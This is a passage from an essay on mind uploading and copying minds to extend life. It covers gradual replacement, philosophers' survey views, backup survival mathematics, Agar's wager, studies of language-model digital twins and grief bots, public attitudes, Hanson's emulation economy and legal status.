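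Arguments from many tiny steps are unreliable, though. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. Weber uses this point and also proposes an explanation of what is lost as replacement gets faster. A car that gets new parts over many years remains the same car, but if mechanics replace every part at once, the result is a different car. Weber explains the contrast by immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states bring about its later ones through processes inside the object. A new part has to work alongside the old ones for a while before it becomes an established part of the object and helps bring about its later states.

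Weber illustrates this with an object of 100 parts in which each new part takes three units of time to become established.

| Parts replaced per unit of time | Time to replace everything | Share of parts that are established |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 units | 97% |
| 5 | 20 units | 85% |
| 10 | 10 units | 70% |
| All at once | None | 0% |

As long as the whole replacement takes longer than one part needs to become established, the figures follow a simple rule:

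established share = 1 − (time one part needs to become established) / (time the whole replacement takes)

If an artificial neuron took a day to become established, replacing the brain over 1,000 days would keep the share at 99.9 percent, and replacing it over ten days would keep it at 90 percent. If it took only a second, a one-hour replacement would keep the share above 99.9 percent. Nobody knows how long it would take, or how to measure it. But each artificial neuron is assumed to do exactly what the old one did from its first signal, so it is hard to see why it would need a day. Weber's account therefore gives a reason not to replace the whole brain at once, but very little reason to spread the replacement over ten years rather than an afternoon.

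The slow pace of the gradual method probably only makes it feel safer. It may matter that a working brain produces each new stage of itself, which does not happen in a destructive scan, but only under some theories. The narrow psychological view requires a continuing brain, while on the wide view it is enough that the scanner passes on the right information. Weber claims only that it is reasonable to prefer the gradual method, which seems right.

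Slow replacement could also produce a duplicate. Surgeons could keep each neuron they removed alive and put them all back together, and after ten years there would be two people with a claim to be Ruth. Wiley and Koene point out that replacement methods, like scans, could in principle leave the original brain intact. The possibility of a duplicate therefore cannot be a reason to reject scanning but accept replacement.

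Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains, most will come to believe that a person survives gradual uploading. That would not prove them right, since a copy made by a destructive scan would also insist that it was the same person. But the forecast that people will copy themselves partly to live longer depends on what they believe about survival, so it could come true even if those beliefs are false.

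### What philosophers think

The largest survey of philosophers on uploading is the 2020 PhilPapers survey. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers around the world, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23 percent) completed the survey between 15 October and 16 November 2020 (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). The exact percentages below come from PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. They count people who accepted or leaned towards an answer, and leave out those who skipped the question or did not know the issue well enough.

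| Question | Answers | Sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation) | Survival 27.46%, death 54.23%, other 18.80% | 1,016 |
| Teletransporter (new matter) | Survival 35.24%, death 40.06%, other 25.52% | 1,575 |
| Personal identity | Psychological view 43.65%, biological view 19.07%, further-fact view 14.86%, other 31.58% | 1,615 |
| Are some future AI systems conscious? | Accept 39.19%, reject 26.83% | 1,092 |
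| Are some current AI systems conscious? | Accept 3.39%, reject 82.42% | 1,092 |

Some totals exceed 100 percent because respondents could endorse more than one answer. The further-fact view holds that identity is something beyond all the physical and psychological facts, such as a soul.

On uploading, 551 philosophers answered that the person would die and 279 that the person would survive. Only a random sixth of respondents had to answer this question, and the other answers came from people who volunteered to do more than the minimum. This hardly affected the result. When Bourget and Chalmers recalculated the figures using only the random sixth, adjusted for gender and specialism, survival stayed at about 25 percent and death rose from 49 to 52 percent, with people who skipped the question included in the total.

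These answers may reflect doubts about consciousness as well as views about identity, because the survey did not tell respondents to assume that the emulation would be conscious. Anyone who thinks a digital emulation would feel nothing has a reason to answer "death". The teletransporter question avoids most of this problem. The machine destroys a person and builds an exact living duplicate from new matter, so few people would doubt that the duplicate was conscious. "Death" led by only about 5 percentage points on that question, compared with 27 for uploading. If philosophers were told to assume that an uploaded copy would be conscious, their answers about uploading would therefore probably be more evenly divided.

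However, doubts about machine consciousness cannot explain every "death" answer. More philosophers accepted that some future AI systems will be conscious than thought a person could survive uploading. If the two samples are comparable, at least 12 percent of philosophers accept that some future AI systems will be conscious but do not accept that a person could survive uploading. The survey took place two years before the launch of ChatGPT, so opinions about AI may have changed since.

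Theories of identity seem to account for much of the disagreement. Chalmers breaks down the results of a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers by theory of identity. The survey asked about the teletransporter but not about uploading. Among supporters of the psychological view, 67 percent chose survival and 22 percent death. Among supporters of the biological view, 12 percent chose survival and 70 percent death.

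## Copying the mind as a way to live longer

A copied mind might outlive its body because software does not depend on any one machine. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, compares uploading with backing up computer files. If an uploaded person's robotic body is destroyed, someone can load the backup into a spare. Walker calls this "virtual immortality" and thinks such a person could last as long as the universe stays habitable. John Danaher, on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2013), reaches the same idea from ordinary medicine. Artificial limbs and implants are usually easier to maintain or replace than the body parts they stand in for, so it may seem natural to replace everything, including the brain.

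The argument assumes that the copy is conscious and that the person continues in it. Even if both are true, backups only reduce the risk of loss, and small yearly risks add up over centuries.

### How long an uploaded person would last

Let h be the yearly risk of permanent loss. If h stays constant, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−ht), and the average lifespan is the area under that curve:

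∫ e^(−ht) dt = 1/h, with the integral running from 0 to infinity

At a constant 1 percent yearly risk of death, the average lifespan is 100 years and the chance of lasting 200 years is e^(−2), or 14 percent. At 0.1 percent, the average is 1,000 years and the chance of lasting 200 is 82 percent. For people today, the risk doubles roughly every eight years in adulthood, which is why hardly anyone lives past 110.

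Suppose n sites each hold a copy, each site has a chance p of losing its copy in any year, and technicians replace lost copies at the end of the year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing every copy in the same year is pⁿ. Some events would destroy all the copies together, however. If the yearly chance of such an event is c, then

h ≈ c + pⁿ

The table uses invented figures of 1 percent for p and 0.1 percent for c.

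| Copies | Average lifespan, independent losses only | Chance of 200 years | Average lifespan with shared risk added | Chance of 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | 14% | 91 years | 11% |
| 2 | 10,000 years | 98% | 910 years | 80% |
| 3 | 1 million years | 99.98% | 999 years | 82% |
| 4 | 100 million years | Over 99.99% | 1,000 years | 82% |

A second copy helps a great deal, but a fourth adds very little protection because almost all the remaining risk by then comes from causes the copies share. An operator could install a faulty update at every site, and a war or a saboteur could reach them all. Rival companies on different continents would be safer hosts, but somebody would still have to pay them. If the money had a 2 percent chance of running out for good each year, the chance of lasting 200 years would be about 2 percent, however many copies existed. Lost copies also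 have to be replaced. Without replacement, three copies last an average of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 0.01, or 183 years, instead of a million.

A person who stopped ageing would live about as long as the uploaded person with four copies. Americans in their early twenties have roughly a 0.1 percent chance of dying in a given year, and anyone who kept that risk indefinitely would live 1,000 years on average. The rate comes from decades without a major war at home, so the long-run risk would be somewhat higher. Copying a mind therefore extends life further than a cure for ageing only if the risks shared by all the copies are smaller than the ordinary risks of having a body. Copying matters much more if nobody finds such a cure.

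### Other routes to a longer mental life

*Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026), a survey in MIT Technology Review, covers several ways of keeping a mind going. The table compares some of them with uploading and anti-ageing treatments.

| Route | What researchers have shown | What they still have to invent |
|---|---|---|
| Giving an old head a new body | A transplanted monkey head can live for hours | A working connection to the new spinal cord |
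| Replacing brain tissue bit by bit | Embryonic neurons can join the circuits of an adult mouse's brain | Full replacement tissue, and a way to keep the memories |
| Preserving the brain for later | Chemicals can preserve the fine structure of a pig's brain | Reliable preservation of people, and any form of revival |
| Uploading | Models built from wiring maps reproduce some fly behaviour | Nearly every step at human scale |
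| Software avatars | Chatbots can imitate a particular person | A way for the person to continue in the avatar |
| Stopping the body's ageing | Some treatments lengthen the lives of laboratory animals | Treatments that do the same for people, again and again |

In the 1970 monkey experiment, the neurosurgeon Robert White moved a rhesus monkey's head onto another monkey's body. The head could move its eyes and mouth but could not control the body, because White had cut the spinal cord. The surgeon Sergio Canavero points to a 2026 experiment in which he and colleagues in Moscow cut the spinal cords of three pigs and treated them with a surgical sealant. All three pigs later stood and walked unsteadily. Grégoire Courtine, who studies spinal rehabilitation, told the magazine that no existing technology could make a head transplant work. Even a perfect operation would do little to extend life,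 because the old brain would keep ageing in its new body.

Replacing brain tissue deals with that problem directly. The neuroscientist Jean Hébert proposes to swap small pieces of ageing cortex for young, laboratory-grown tissue, with time between operations for the brain to adapt. Patients with slow-growing tumours provide some evidence that it can, since they sometimes keep abilities such as speech because other regions take over from the one the tumour destroys. But a memory stored in the removed piece might be lost. The method's great advantage is that the new tissue is alive and the patient remains one continuous organism, so most doubts about silicon copies do not apply.

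Preserving a brain postpones the problem of copying it. In *Less Dead*, the brain preservation company Nectome describes a method that it says can keep every synapse intact for hundreds of years in the cold, though its results in people have been much worse than in pigs. A press report reproduced in Prisco's *Huge leap for brain preservation* (2026) says the company will now offer the method to terminally ill people. McKenzie and colleagues do not expect anyone to be able to preserve a person reversibly any time soon, so these patients would depend on future technology to repair or copy their brains. The neuroscientist Michael Hendricks, quoted in Fortune (2018), called that an "abjectly false hope" and said it was certainly impossible with the frozen tissue that cryonics companies store. Chemical fixation prevents some of the damage that freezing causes, but it does not make progress towards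 revival.

There is also no way to back up a preserved brain before scanning it. If the risk of losing it is 1 percent a year, it has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century.

### Agar's wager

Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that anyone with a good biological alternative should refuse to upload. The argument is modeled on Blaise Pascal's, that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God, but Agar's version has finite stakes. If Kurzweil is right about machines, the upload is conscious and the person lives on with greater powers, but if Searle is right, the person dies. Agar thinks that someone who is 80 percent sure of Kurzweil's view should still refuse.

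Danaher turned the wager into a comparison of expected values for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Let p be the chance of surviving, U the value of life as an upload and B the value of the best life without uploading. If death has a value of zero, uploading is the better bet only when

p × U > B

The table uses Agar's 80 percent and invented values.

| Choice | Kurzweil is right (80%) | Searle is right (20%) | Expected value |
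|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, with a long biological life ahead | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Upload, if that life is slightly better | 110 | 0 | 88 |
| Upload, if that life is twice as good | 200 | 0 | 160 |
| Refuse, with a week to live | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On these figures, a healthy person should upload if life as an upload is more than 25 percent better, so Agar has to argue that the extra benefit is small. He compares two lottery tickets, one with a one-in-ten chance of $1 million and one with a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million. Both are worth $100,000 on average, but most people would prefer the first, because a million dollars already buys most of what they want. Similarly, a long and healthy biological life would satisfy most of the desires people have now. Vastly greater intelligence might even remove some of those desires. Agar suspects that parents would dread losing their concern for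 their children as much as losing the ability to protect them.

Agar also has to assume that medicine will make the long biological life possible. He relies on the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey's idea of longevity escape velocity, the point at which new treatments add years to people's lives faster than the years pass. Agar expects medicine to reach it before anyone can upload, since uploading would need a "completed neuroscience". That overstates the difficulty, because copying a brain does not require a full theory of how it works. Nobody has shown that medicine can reach escape velocity, so it is a guess which would come first.

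In an earlier version, Agar wrote that any chance above zero of Searle being right was enough. Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, objects that by this standard nobody should cross a road. Agar accepted the point and, according to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), now argues that the risk is substantial because well-informed people disagree about machine minds, and each side should take seriously the possibility that it is wrong. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 27 percent of philosophers thought a person would survive uploading. If p were 27 percent, life as an upload would need to be about 3.7 times as good as the alternative, although the share of philosophers who hold a view is not the probability that it is true.

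Levy also says that Agar judges the benefits from the wrong starting point. Most people would take a certain £1 million over a 1 percent chance of £150 million, but a multimillionaire might gamble, and people with very long lives might likewise want more than biology can give them. However, a multimillionaire who loses the bet misses out on £1 million and keeps the fortune, while an uploader who loses the bet loses everything. That loss is worse for someone who already has a long life.

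Agar concedes that his argument has much less force for someone who is about to die. In the table, the person with a week to live should upload even if the chance of survival is only 1 percent. Walker extends the point with a story about aliens who warn someone that they will have a massive stroke that night. The aliens can make a healthy replica, but only one of the two bodies may survive. In an informal poll, most people Walker asked preferred that the replica survive. Dementia is the closest real case. McKenzie and colleagues use the term information-theoretic death for the loss of so much brain structure that even repairing the brain would not restore the original person. If a patient with dementia waited for a natural death, too little of the brain's structure might remain to copy, but acting early would mean giving up good months or years.

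Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation has long seen uploading as a treatment for the dying. *Killed by bad philosophy* (Hayworth, 2010) opens with a patient whose brain aneurysm is about to burst and presents preservation followed by uploading as a cure for death. But when the startup Nectome planned to work with people choosing assisted suicide, he said in MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind uploading service that is 100 percent fatal* that this could look like "enticing someone to commit suicide".

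People could delay uploading until they had used every biological treatment that works. The wager would then be advice about when to upload, and it would greatly reduce demand for uploading only if medicine made it rare for people to run out of treatments.

### Hauskeller's doubts about leaving the body

Even a conscious copy might have a poorer life than the person it came from. Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, doubts that anyone can separate a mind from its body. He objects to comparing a mind to a novel that survives in any copy, because a story needs a reader. Two people absorbed in the same page at the same moment may have identical thoughts but are still two people. He thinks a mind similarly needs a self, and that copying the thoughts does not copy the self. He adds that awareness is a way of processing information, not another piece of information that a scanner could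 record.

That last point is a good objection to calling a stored scan a mind. It is weaker against a running emulation, which is supposed to reproduce how the brain processes information as well as what it contains. A functionalist would say that reproducing both is enough to make a mind.

Hauskeller also argues that the effects of brain damage do not prove that the brain produces the mind. Painting a window black stops people seeing through it, but the window never produced their sight. The analogy fits blindness better than it fits other effects of brain damage, such as a cautious person becoming reckless, because painting a window does not change what the viewer wants to look at.

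His remarks about the body are more persuasive. Every self anyone has met had a body, and friends know each other partly by how they smile or sip their tea. He concludes that the best an upload could hope for is a "stripped-down, rudimentary self". A robotic or simulated body might restore much of what was missing, though nobody knows how good the substitute would feel. Simulating a body would take little computing power compared with simulating a brain. If life as an upload were worth only 60 in the table above, a healthy person should refuse even when certain of surviving, but the person with a week to live should still accept.

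### Abuse, alteration and dependence

The wager gives death a value of zero, the lowest of any outcome, but an upload could suffer a fate worse than death. The LessWrong post *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, which discusses Agar's paper, cites the writer Gwern's warning that a sadist could make millions of copies of an upload and torture them for what felt like aeons. If the dying person faces a 1 percent chance of something that bad, with a value of −10,000, and a 79 percent chance of a good life worth 110, the expected value of uploading falls from 88 to −13, and refusing becomes the better choice. The 1 percent and the −10,000 are guesses, but they show how much the case for uploading depends on security.

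Backups increase the risk that a mind will be stolen. If thieves have a 0.1 percent chance of stealing any given copy each year, one copy has an 18 percent chance of being stolen over 200 years. With five copies, the chance that thieves get at least one is 63 percent. Owners could encrypt stored copies and divide the key among several people, but the computer that runs a copy has to be able to read it. No one could be sure of recovering a stolen mind, because the thief might have copied it.

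The company that runs an upload would have more power over it than any landlord or hospital has over a person. It could raise its prices, run the upload more slowly or switch it off. Walker imagines people uploading at kiosks owned by the largest corporation of the late twenty-first century. Hardware trends could bring the cost of running an upload down to $10 an hour within a few decades, which is $87,600 a year. Paying that indefinitely would take a fund of about $4.4 million earning 2 percent above inflation.

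An operator could also edit a customer's memories or values. Asking for consent afterwards would not protect the customer, because the edit could have caused them to consent. People who choose preservation would have even less control. Prisco reports that Nectome's patients must donate their brains and bodies to scientific research. After death, they could not object to how anyone reads, alters or runs what the company has kept.

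## What people do and say about copying themselves

Copying minds will extend lives only if people choose to be copied. Nobody can buy a working copy of their brain yet, so the evidence about demand is indirect. It includes surveys, experiments, and the software imitations people already make of themselves and of relatives who have died.

### How behavioural imitations work

A behavioural imitation combines a general-purpose language model with a record of one person, such as an interview, survey answers, old messages or voice recordings. The simplest method is to paste the record into the model's instructions and tell it to answer as that person would. If the record is too long, software can search it at each turn and add only the relevant passages. Developers can also train the model further on the person's messages, which changes the model itself.

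### How well imitations predict people's answers

The best-known test began at Stanford University in 2024. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each on their lives and opinions. The participants also took a personality test, played economic games for real money and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. A language model then used each person's interview transcript to predict their answers.

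The first version became known for an accuracy of 85 percent on the General Social Survey. That figure allows for the fact that people do not always repeat their own answers:

relative accuracy = share of answers the imitation gets right / share the person repeats two weeks later

The team has since repeated the analysis with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, leaving out survey questions that overlapped with the interview.

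| Source of the answers | Share correct | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer every time | 59.3% | 75% |
| Imitation from demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Imitation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Imitation from the interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A relative accuracy of 85 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the most common answer already achieves 75 percent. Still, using the interview closes half the gap between that crude method and how consistently people repeat their own answers, and adding survey answers closes two-thirds of it.

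The imitations did much worse at predicting what people would do with money. In the economic games, the imitation with the most information had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves but not how they act when something is at stake.

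Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built imitations of people, often called digital twins, from the people's answers to more than 500 questions. They then compared each twin with its human on 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms, across 19 new studies. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748. Twins built from 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and the same model with no personal information scored 0.734.

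The extra information was more useful for telling people apart. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while the full twins answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order. Correlation measures how well the twins' answers track such differences between people, with 0 meaning no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It averaged 0.197 for the full twins and 0.145 for the demographic ones, so even the full twins distinguished people poorly.

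Twins also tend to be too rational. Avoiding their originals' mistakes makes them less accurate copies, though it may make them better advisers. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested six models on 16 effects that a human sample had shown, most of them common errors of judgement. The models reproduced between 5 and 11 of them. A misleading figure usually pulls people's estimates of the number of African countries towards it, but one model's twins gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95 percent of cases. In a vaccine scenario, about 45 percent of people typically refuse the vaccine, but with five of the models, between 0.2 and 9.4 percent of the twins did.

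Park and colleagues' newer results are more encouraging. Their fullest imitations agreed with the person 73 percent of the time and with a generic imitation 64 percent of the time, whereas Peng and colleagues' twins were closer to the generic model than to the people they imitated. The newer model may explain some of the difference. The questions probably matter too, because the General Social Survey asks about subjects such as work, family and politics, which the interviews covered at length, while Peng and colleagues put people in unfamiliar situations. An imitation would need to handle such situations well for someone hoping to live on through it.

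### Whether friends can tell the difference

In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built several imitations of one volunteer from ten years of the volunteer's private messages. Judges ranked the imitations' answers alongside the volunteer's own. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, ranked some of the imitations above the real answers. Seven acquaintances chose the real answers most often. Training a model on the messages helped it match the volunteer's style, letting it search them helped it match the volunteer's opinions, and combining the two methods worked best.

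Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, used live chat to test a system that imitated one of the researchers. It drew on an archive of 434,085 messages, a personality test and a 2,400-word autobiography. In 20 games, a friend chatted with the researcher and the imitation at the same time, then tried to pick the real one. Thirteen friends chose correctly. Random guessing would average 10 correct answers, and would give a result at least this far from 10 about a quarter of the time. In ten other games, the imitation competed with a friend who was pretending to be the researcher, and the judge preferred the imitation in seven, which could also easily be luck.

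Players in this game often misidentify their friends, even when everyone is human. When Wellyanto and colleagues ran it that way, people identified the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, although their average confidence was 80 percent. The game also tested the researcher's manner much more than his memories, because the rules banned personal questions and players spent up to ten minutes discussing problems such as how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper.

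Both teams used models that were old by late 2026, so better imitations are probably already possible. Two more centuries of progress could make them extremely convincing.

### Services that imitate the dead

Startups now build simulations of dead people from their emails, photos and voice recordings, according to CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*. One company, HereAfter AI, lets relatives ask questions and hear answers in the person's recorded voice. Many mourners use an ordinary chatbot instead. In *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to a simulation of a dead person for at least a month, and 17 of them had used the general-purpose chatbot Doubao.

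The number of users is uncertain. *The Dead Still Speak* (O'Sullivan, 2026) attributes a figure of "millions" to the journal *Nature*, but this is second-hand and does not show how many people used an imitation more than once.

Most of the people in Li and Lan's study were mourning a parent or grandparent, and they shaped the imitation to suit themselves. The result was closer to the mourner's own view of the dead person than to a copy of that person. One woman left out anything that might shame her grandmother. Another told a chatbot, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." A man excused his imitation uncle's memory lapses as a result of age.

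Many users found the chatbot imitation comforting. One had felt guilty for thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead, and felt forgiven after talking to the imitation. But the imitation can alter what people remember. A woman showed the chatbot a photograph, and it described her grandmother telling her to wear a scarf on a windy day. She could not tell whether she had forgotten this or the chatbot had made it up. The philosopher Helena Ward calls this kind of harm "mnemonic distortion" (SmarterArticles, *The Dead Did Not Say That*, 2026).

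In *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026), Manning, Sullivan and colleagues had 16 bereaved people chat with two versions of someone they had lost. One version spoke as the dead person, and the other talked about them in the third person. Participants cared more about whether the conversation felt right than whether the facts were correct. They found the first-person version more immediate but worried about relying on it too much.

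Neither study compared users with similar mourners who had no chatbot, so neither can show whether imitations help people recover from grief. Li and Lan also interviewed only people who had used a chatbot for at least a month, which probably excluded those who tried one and hated it.

Services that sell chatbot imitations of the dead are weak evidence that people want to copy themselves, because survivors are usually the ones who want the imitation. These services could even reduce demand for uploading. If a cheap chatbot is enough to comfort a family, the main remaining reason to pay for an emulation is the dying person's own hope of continuing.

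### Rothblatt's mindclones

The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt thinks that records of a person's life could be used to create a copy of their mind. In the book *Virtually Human*, quoted by Hiscott in the Daily Dot, she calls the collected records a "mindfile". Software called "mindware" would adjust its own ways of thinking and feeling to match the mindfile, much as someone adjusts sliders in a photo editor. The result would be a "mindclone", which she expects to be conscious. WNYC's *Technology Exists That Can Mimic Human Consciousness* (2014) summarises her view that an active social media user is already creating something close to a backup of their mind.

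Rothblatt argues in a piece for IEET that if a person's body died, declaring their mindclone dead would seem as wrong as declaring someone dead for becoming paraplegic. The person would have achieved "techno-immortality", since the mindclone could move to new hardware just as people copy old books into new formats.

Social media posts have so far been a poor basis for copying someone's personality. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four older models people's Facebook posts and asked them to complete a personality test as those people. The posts did not consistently improve the answers, and adding more posts did not reliably reduce the errors. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a person's actual personality scores, its answers were much more consistent with them. Setting Rothblatt's sliders therefore seems easier than inferring the right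 settings from someone's posts.

Longer records may not solve this problem. When Park and colleagues removed 80 percent of each interview, accuracy fell by only 2.3 percentage points, so most of the transcript added little. Guo and colleagues found that their imitation stopped improving after about eight years of messages. Better models might extract more from the same record, but they can't recover a private memory that left no trace in it.

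Rothblatt (2008) proposed a test for whether a mindclone continues the original person's consciousness. Two teams of two psychologists would judge the mindclone, and it would pass if their verdicts agreed with a correlation of 0.8. But agreement between judges shows only that they respond to the same evidence in the same way. A good enough imitation would convince both teams even if it was not conscious. Even a conscious mindclone would face the duplication problem, because it could run while the original person was alive.

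A review in The Escapist criticises Rothblatt for moving too quickly past practical conflicts. Someone with Alzheimer's disease might disagree with their mindclone about their own care, and it is unclear whether the mindclone should be able to overrule them. Cruel people could also live on as mindclones and keep tormenting their victims.

### Approval and willingness

The psychologist Michael Laakasuo has studied what ordinary people think of uploading. Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, ran four studies in 2018 with 952 participants in total. The LessWrong post *study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload* quotes their main results:

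| More likely to approve | More likely to condemn |
|---|---|
| People familiar with science fiction | People who value moral purity |
| People anxious about death | People easily disgusted by sexual matters |
| People who condemn suicide | Older people |

Religious participants were also less approving in an American sample, but not in a Finnish one. PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* reports that Laakasuo's later research found more support among people high in Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others and believe that the ends justify the means.

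The result for death anxiety fits the forecast that people will copy themselves partly to live longer. The result for suicide suggests that many participants saw uploading as a way to survive. If they had seen it as suicide, people who condemn suicide would probably have condemned uploading too.

If people become more hostile to uploading as they get older, those with the most to gain will be the least interested. If instead today's older people are hostile because they grew up with less science fiction and fewer computers, approval should rise as younger generations replace them. A single round of studies cannot show which explanation is right. Laakasuo and colleagues set out to explain why people's views differ, so their results do not show what share of the public approves.

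People can approve of uploading without wanting it for themselves. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked a representative sample of American adults about medical treatments that would let people live to at least 120. In that survey, 38 percent said they would want the treatments and 56 percent said they would not, but 68 percent thought most other people would want them. The question was about ordinary medicine, which, unlike uploading, raises no doubts about consciousness or identity, so personal willingness to upload might well be lower.

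Brain preservation requires a much stronger commitment. The first cryonics patient entered storage in 1967. By the early 2020s, cryonics organisations had preserved roughly 500 people, and a few thousand more had signed up, fewer than one person in a million worldwide. Some of them hope doctors will repair their bodies, so not all would choose to be uploaded.

These low numbers are weak evidence of what demand would be for a proven technology. Preservation is expensive, nobody has been revived, and most US doctors in the survey described earlier did not find revival plausible. Many more people might choose copying if they could talk to friends who had already done it. But the figures show that fear of death alone has not led many people to take a small chance of avoiding it.

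### A few people copied many times

Even if almost everyone refuses, there could still be billions of copies. Robin Hanson made this argument in 1994 and developed it in the book *The Age of Em* (2016), where "em" is short for emulation. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A company scans one skilled worker who is willing to be copied.
2. Each copy starts with the worker's full training, so the company does not have to teach it anything.
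3. Employers keep adding copies as long as an hour of a copy's work is worth more than the computer time it uses.
4. Competition between copies pushes their wages down towards the cost of running them.

Copies can multiply extremely fast, with one worker becoming more than a billion after 30 doublings. Employers would favour the most productive volunteers, so most copies could come from a tiny number of people. The few thousand people who have signed up for cryonics are more than enough for Hanson's scenario, although they are far too few to make copying a normal part of life.

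The argument depends on copies being cheaper than every alternative. Let w be the value of an hour's work, c the cost of running a copy for an hour and a the cost of having an AI system do the same work. An employer will choose the copy only if

c < w and c < a

Hanson expected emulation to arrive before other kinds of AI could do most jobs, in which case only the first condition matters. If capable AI comes first, as now seems more likely, the second condition is very hard to meet. By the estimates given earlier, an emulation needs about 10,000 times as much computing power as a machine with the brain's abilities. If a copy cost $10 an hour to run, that machine would cost a tenth of a cent an hour on the same hardware. The ratio is uncertain, but the costs would be similar only if it were too high by a factor of thousands.

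Some demand for copied workers could remain. People might pay to work with a particular singer or surgeon, or trust a copied human with decisions they would not leave to an AI. Governments might restrict AI but allow emulations. Busy people might want copies of themselves, though a behavioural imitation that answers their email would be much cheaper and need no brain scan.

If copied workers became common, they would fulfil only part of the forecast, because people would have made synthetic copies of human minds mainly for their labour. The wish to live longer would be one of the reasons only if it helped persuade the original volunteers to be copied.

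### The legal status of a copy

Hanson's scenario also depends on whether the law treats a copy as property or as a person. An owner can run a copy that is property without pay and delete it when the job is done. If the copy is a person, laws against slavery and murder should apply, and the original worker's consent to being copied would not settle what employers may do to the copy.

Existing law offers a copy very little protection. Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. The legislators were not thinking of emulated people, so a court might have to decide whether an emulation counts as AI. But the law can grant personhood to non-humans, as it does with companies. Someone planning to be copied could also leave money to a trust or company to pay for the computer that runs the copy, although human trustees would control the money.

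Most American states define death as the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the whole brain. Destructive scanning takes the brain apart, so a person scanned this way would be dead by that definition, and their property would pass to their heirs even if a copy asked for it back. Scanning a living person this way would probably count as killing them unless lawmakers created an exception.

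Rothblatt wants the law to recognise mindclones. In *Human Rights for Cyberconscious Beings*, an excerpt from *Virtually Human* published by IEET, she argues that a society able to protect the lives of serial killers can surely protect peaceful mindclones. The comparison assumes that mindclones are conscious, as serial killers are, but critics dispute this. The doubt is weaker for an emulation, because it reproduces the brain's internal workings.

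Rothblatt also expects conscious copies to claim the right to continue their originals' activity as citizens, according to Nextgov's *Could We All Have Cyber Doppelgängers in the Future?* (2015). This claim goes further than personhood, because a court could decide that a copy is a new person with no right to the original's house, marriage or vote. If every copy inherited a vote, a rich candidate could win an election by making enough copies of one supporter. If all the copies had to share one vote, each would have fewer rights than other people, even though their lives and opinions would soon differ.

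Behavioural imitations raise questions of consent that courts could face much sooner. The researcher in Wellyanto and colleagues' study had written only 39 percent of the messages in the archive. The other 2,949 people in his conversations had written the rest, so the team removed names and sensitive conversations before using the archive. A mourner who uses a general-purpose chatbot to imitate a dead person may not take these precautions. The dead person may never have agreed to the imitation either. The European Union's data protection law does not cover the dead, though member states can pass their own rules.

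Religious objections could influence these laws. In *Uploading Yourself to the Cloud*, Hughes and Eisikovits recommend an essay by the theologian Ted Peters on whether various Christian views of the soul are compatible with uploading. If the soul is separate from the body, a brain scan might copy a person's memories and leave the soul behind. If a person is a unity of body and soul, a mind without its body might not be a whole person. Neither view necessarily forbids making a copy, but both give believers a reason to doubt that they would survive as the copy. Religious opposition might keep copying illegal in some countries but not others, and people who wanted a copy could then travel to get one, as some already do for assisted dying.
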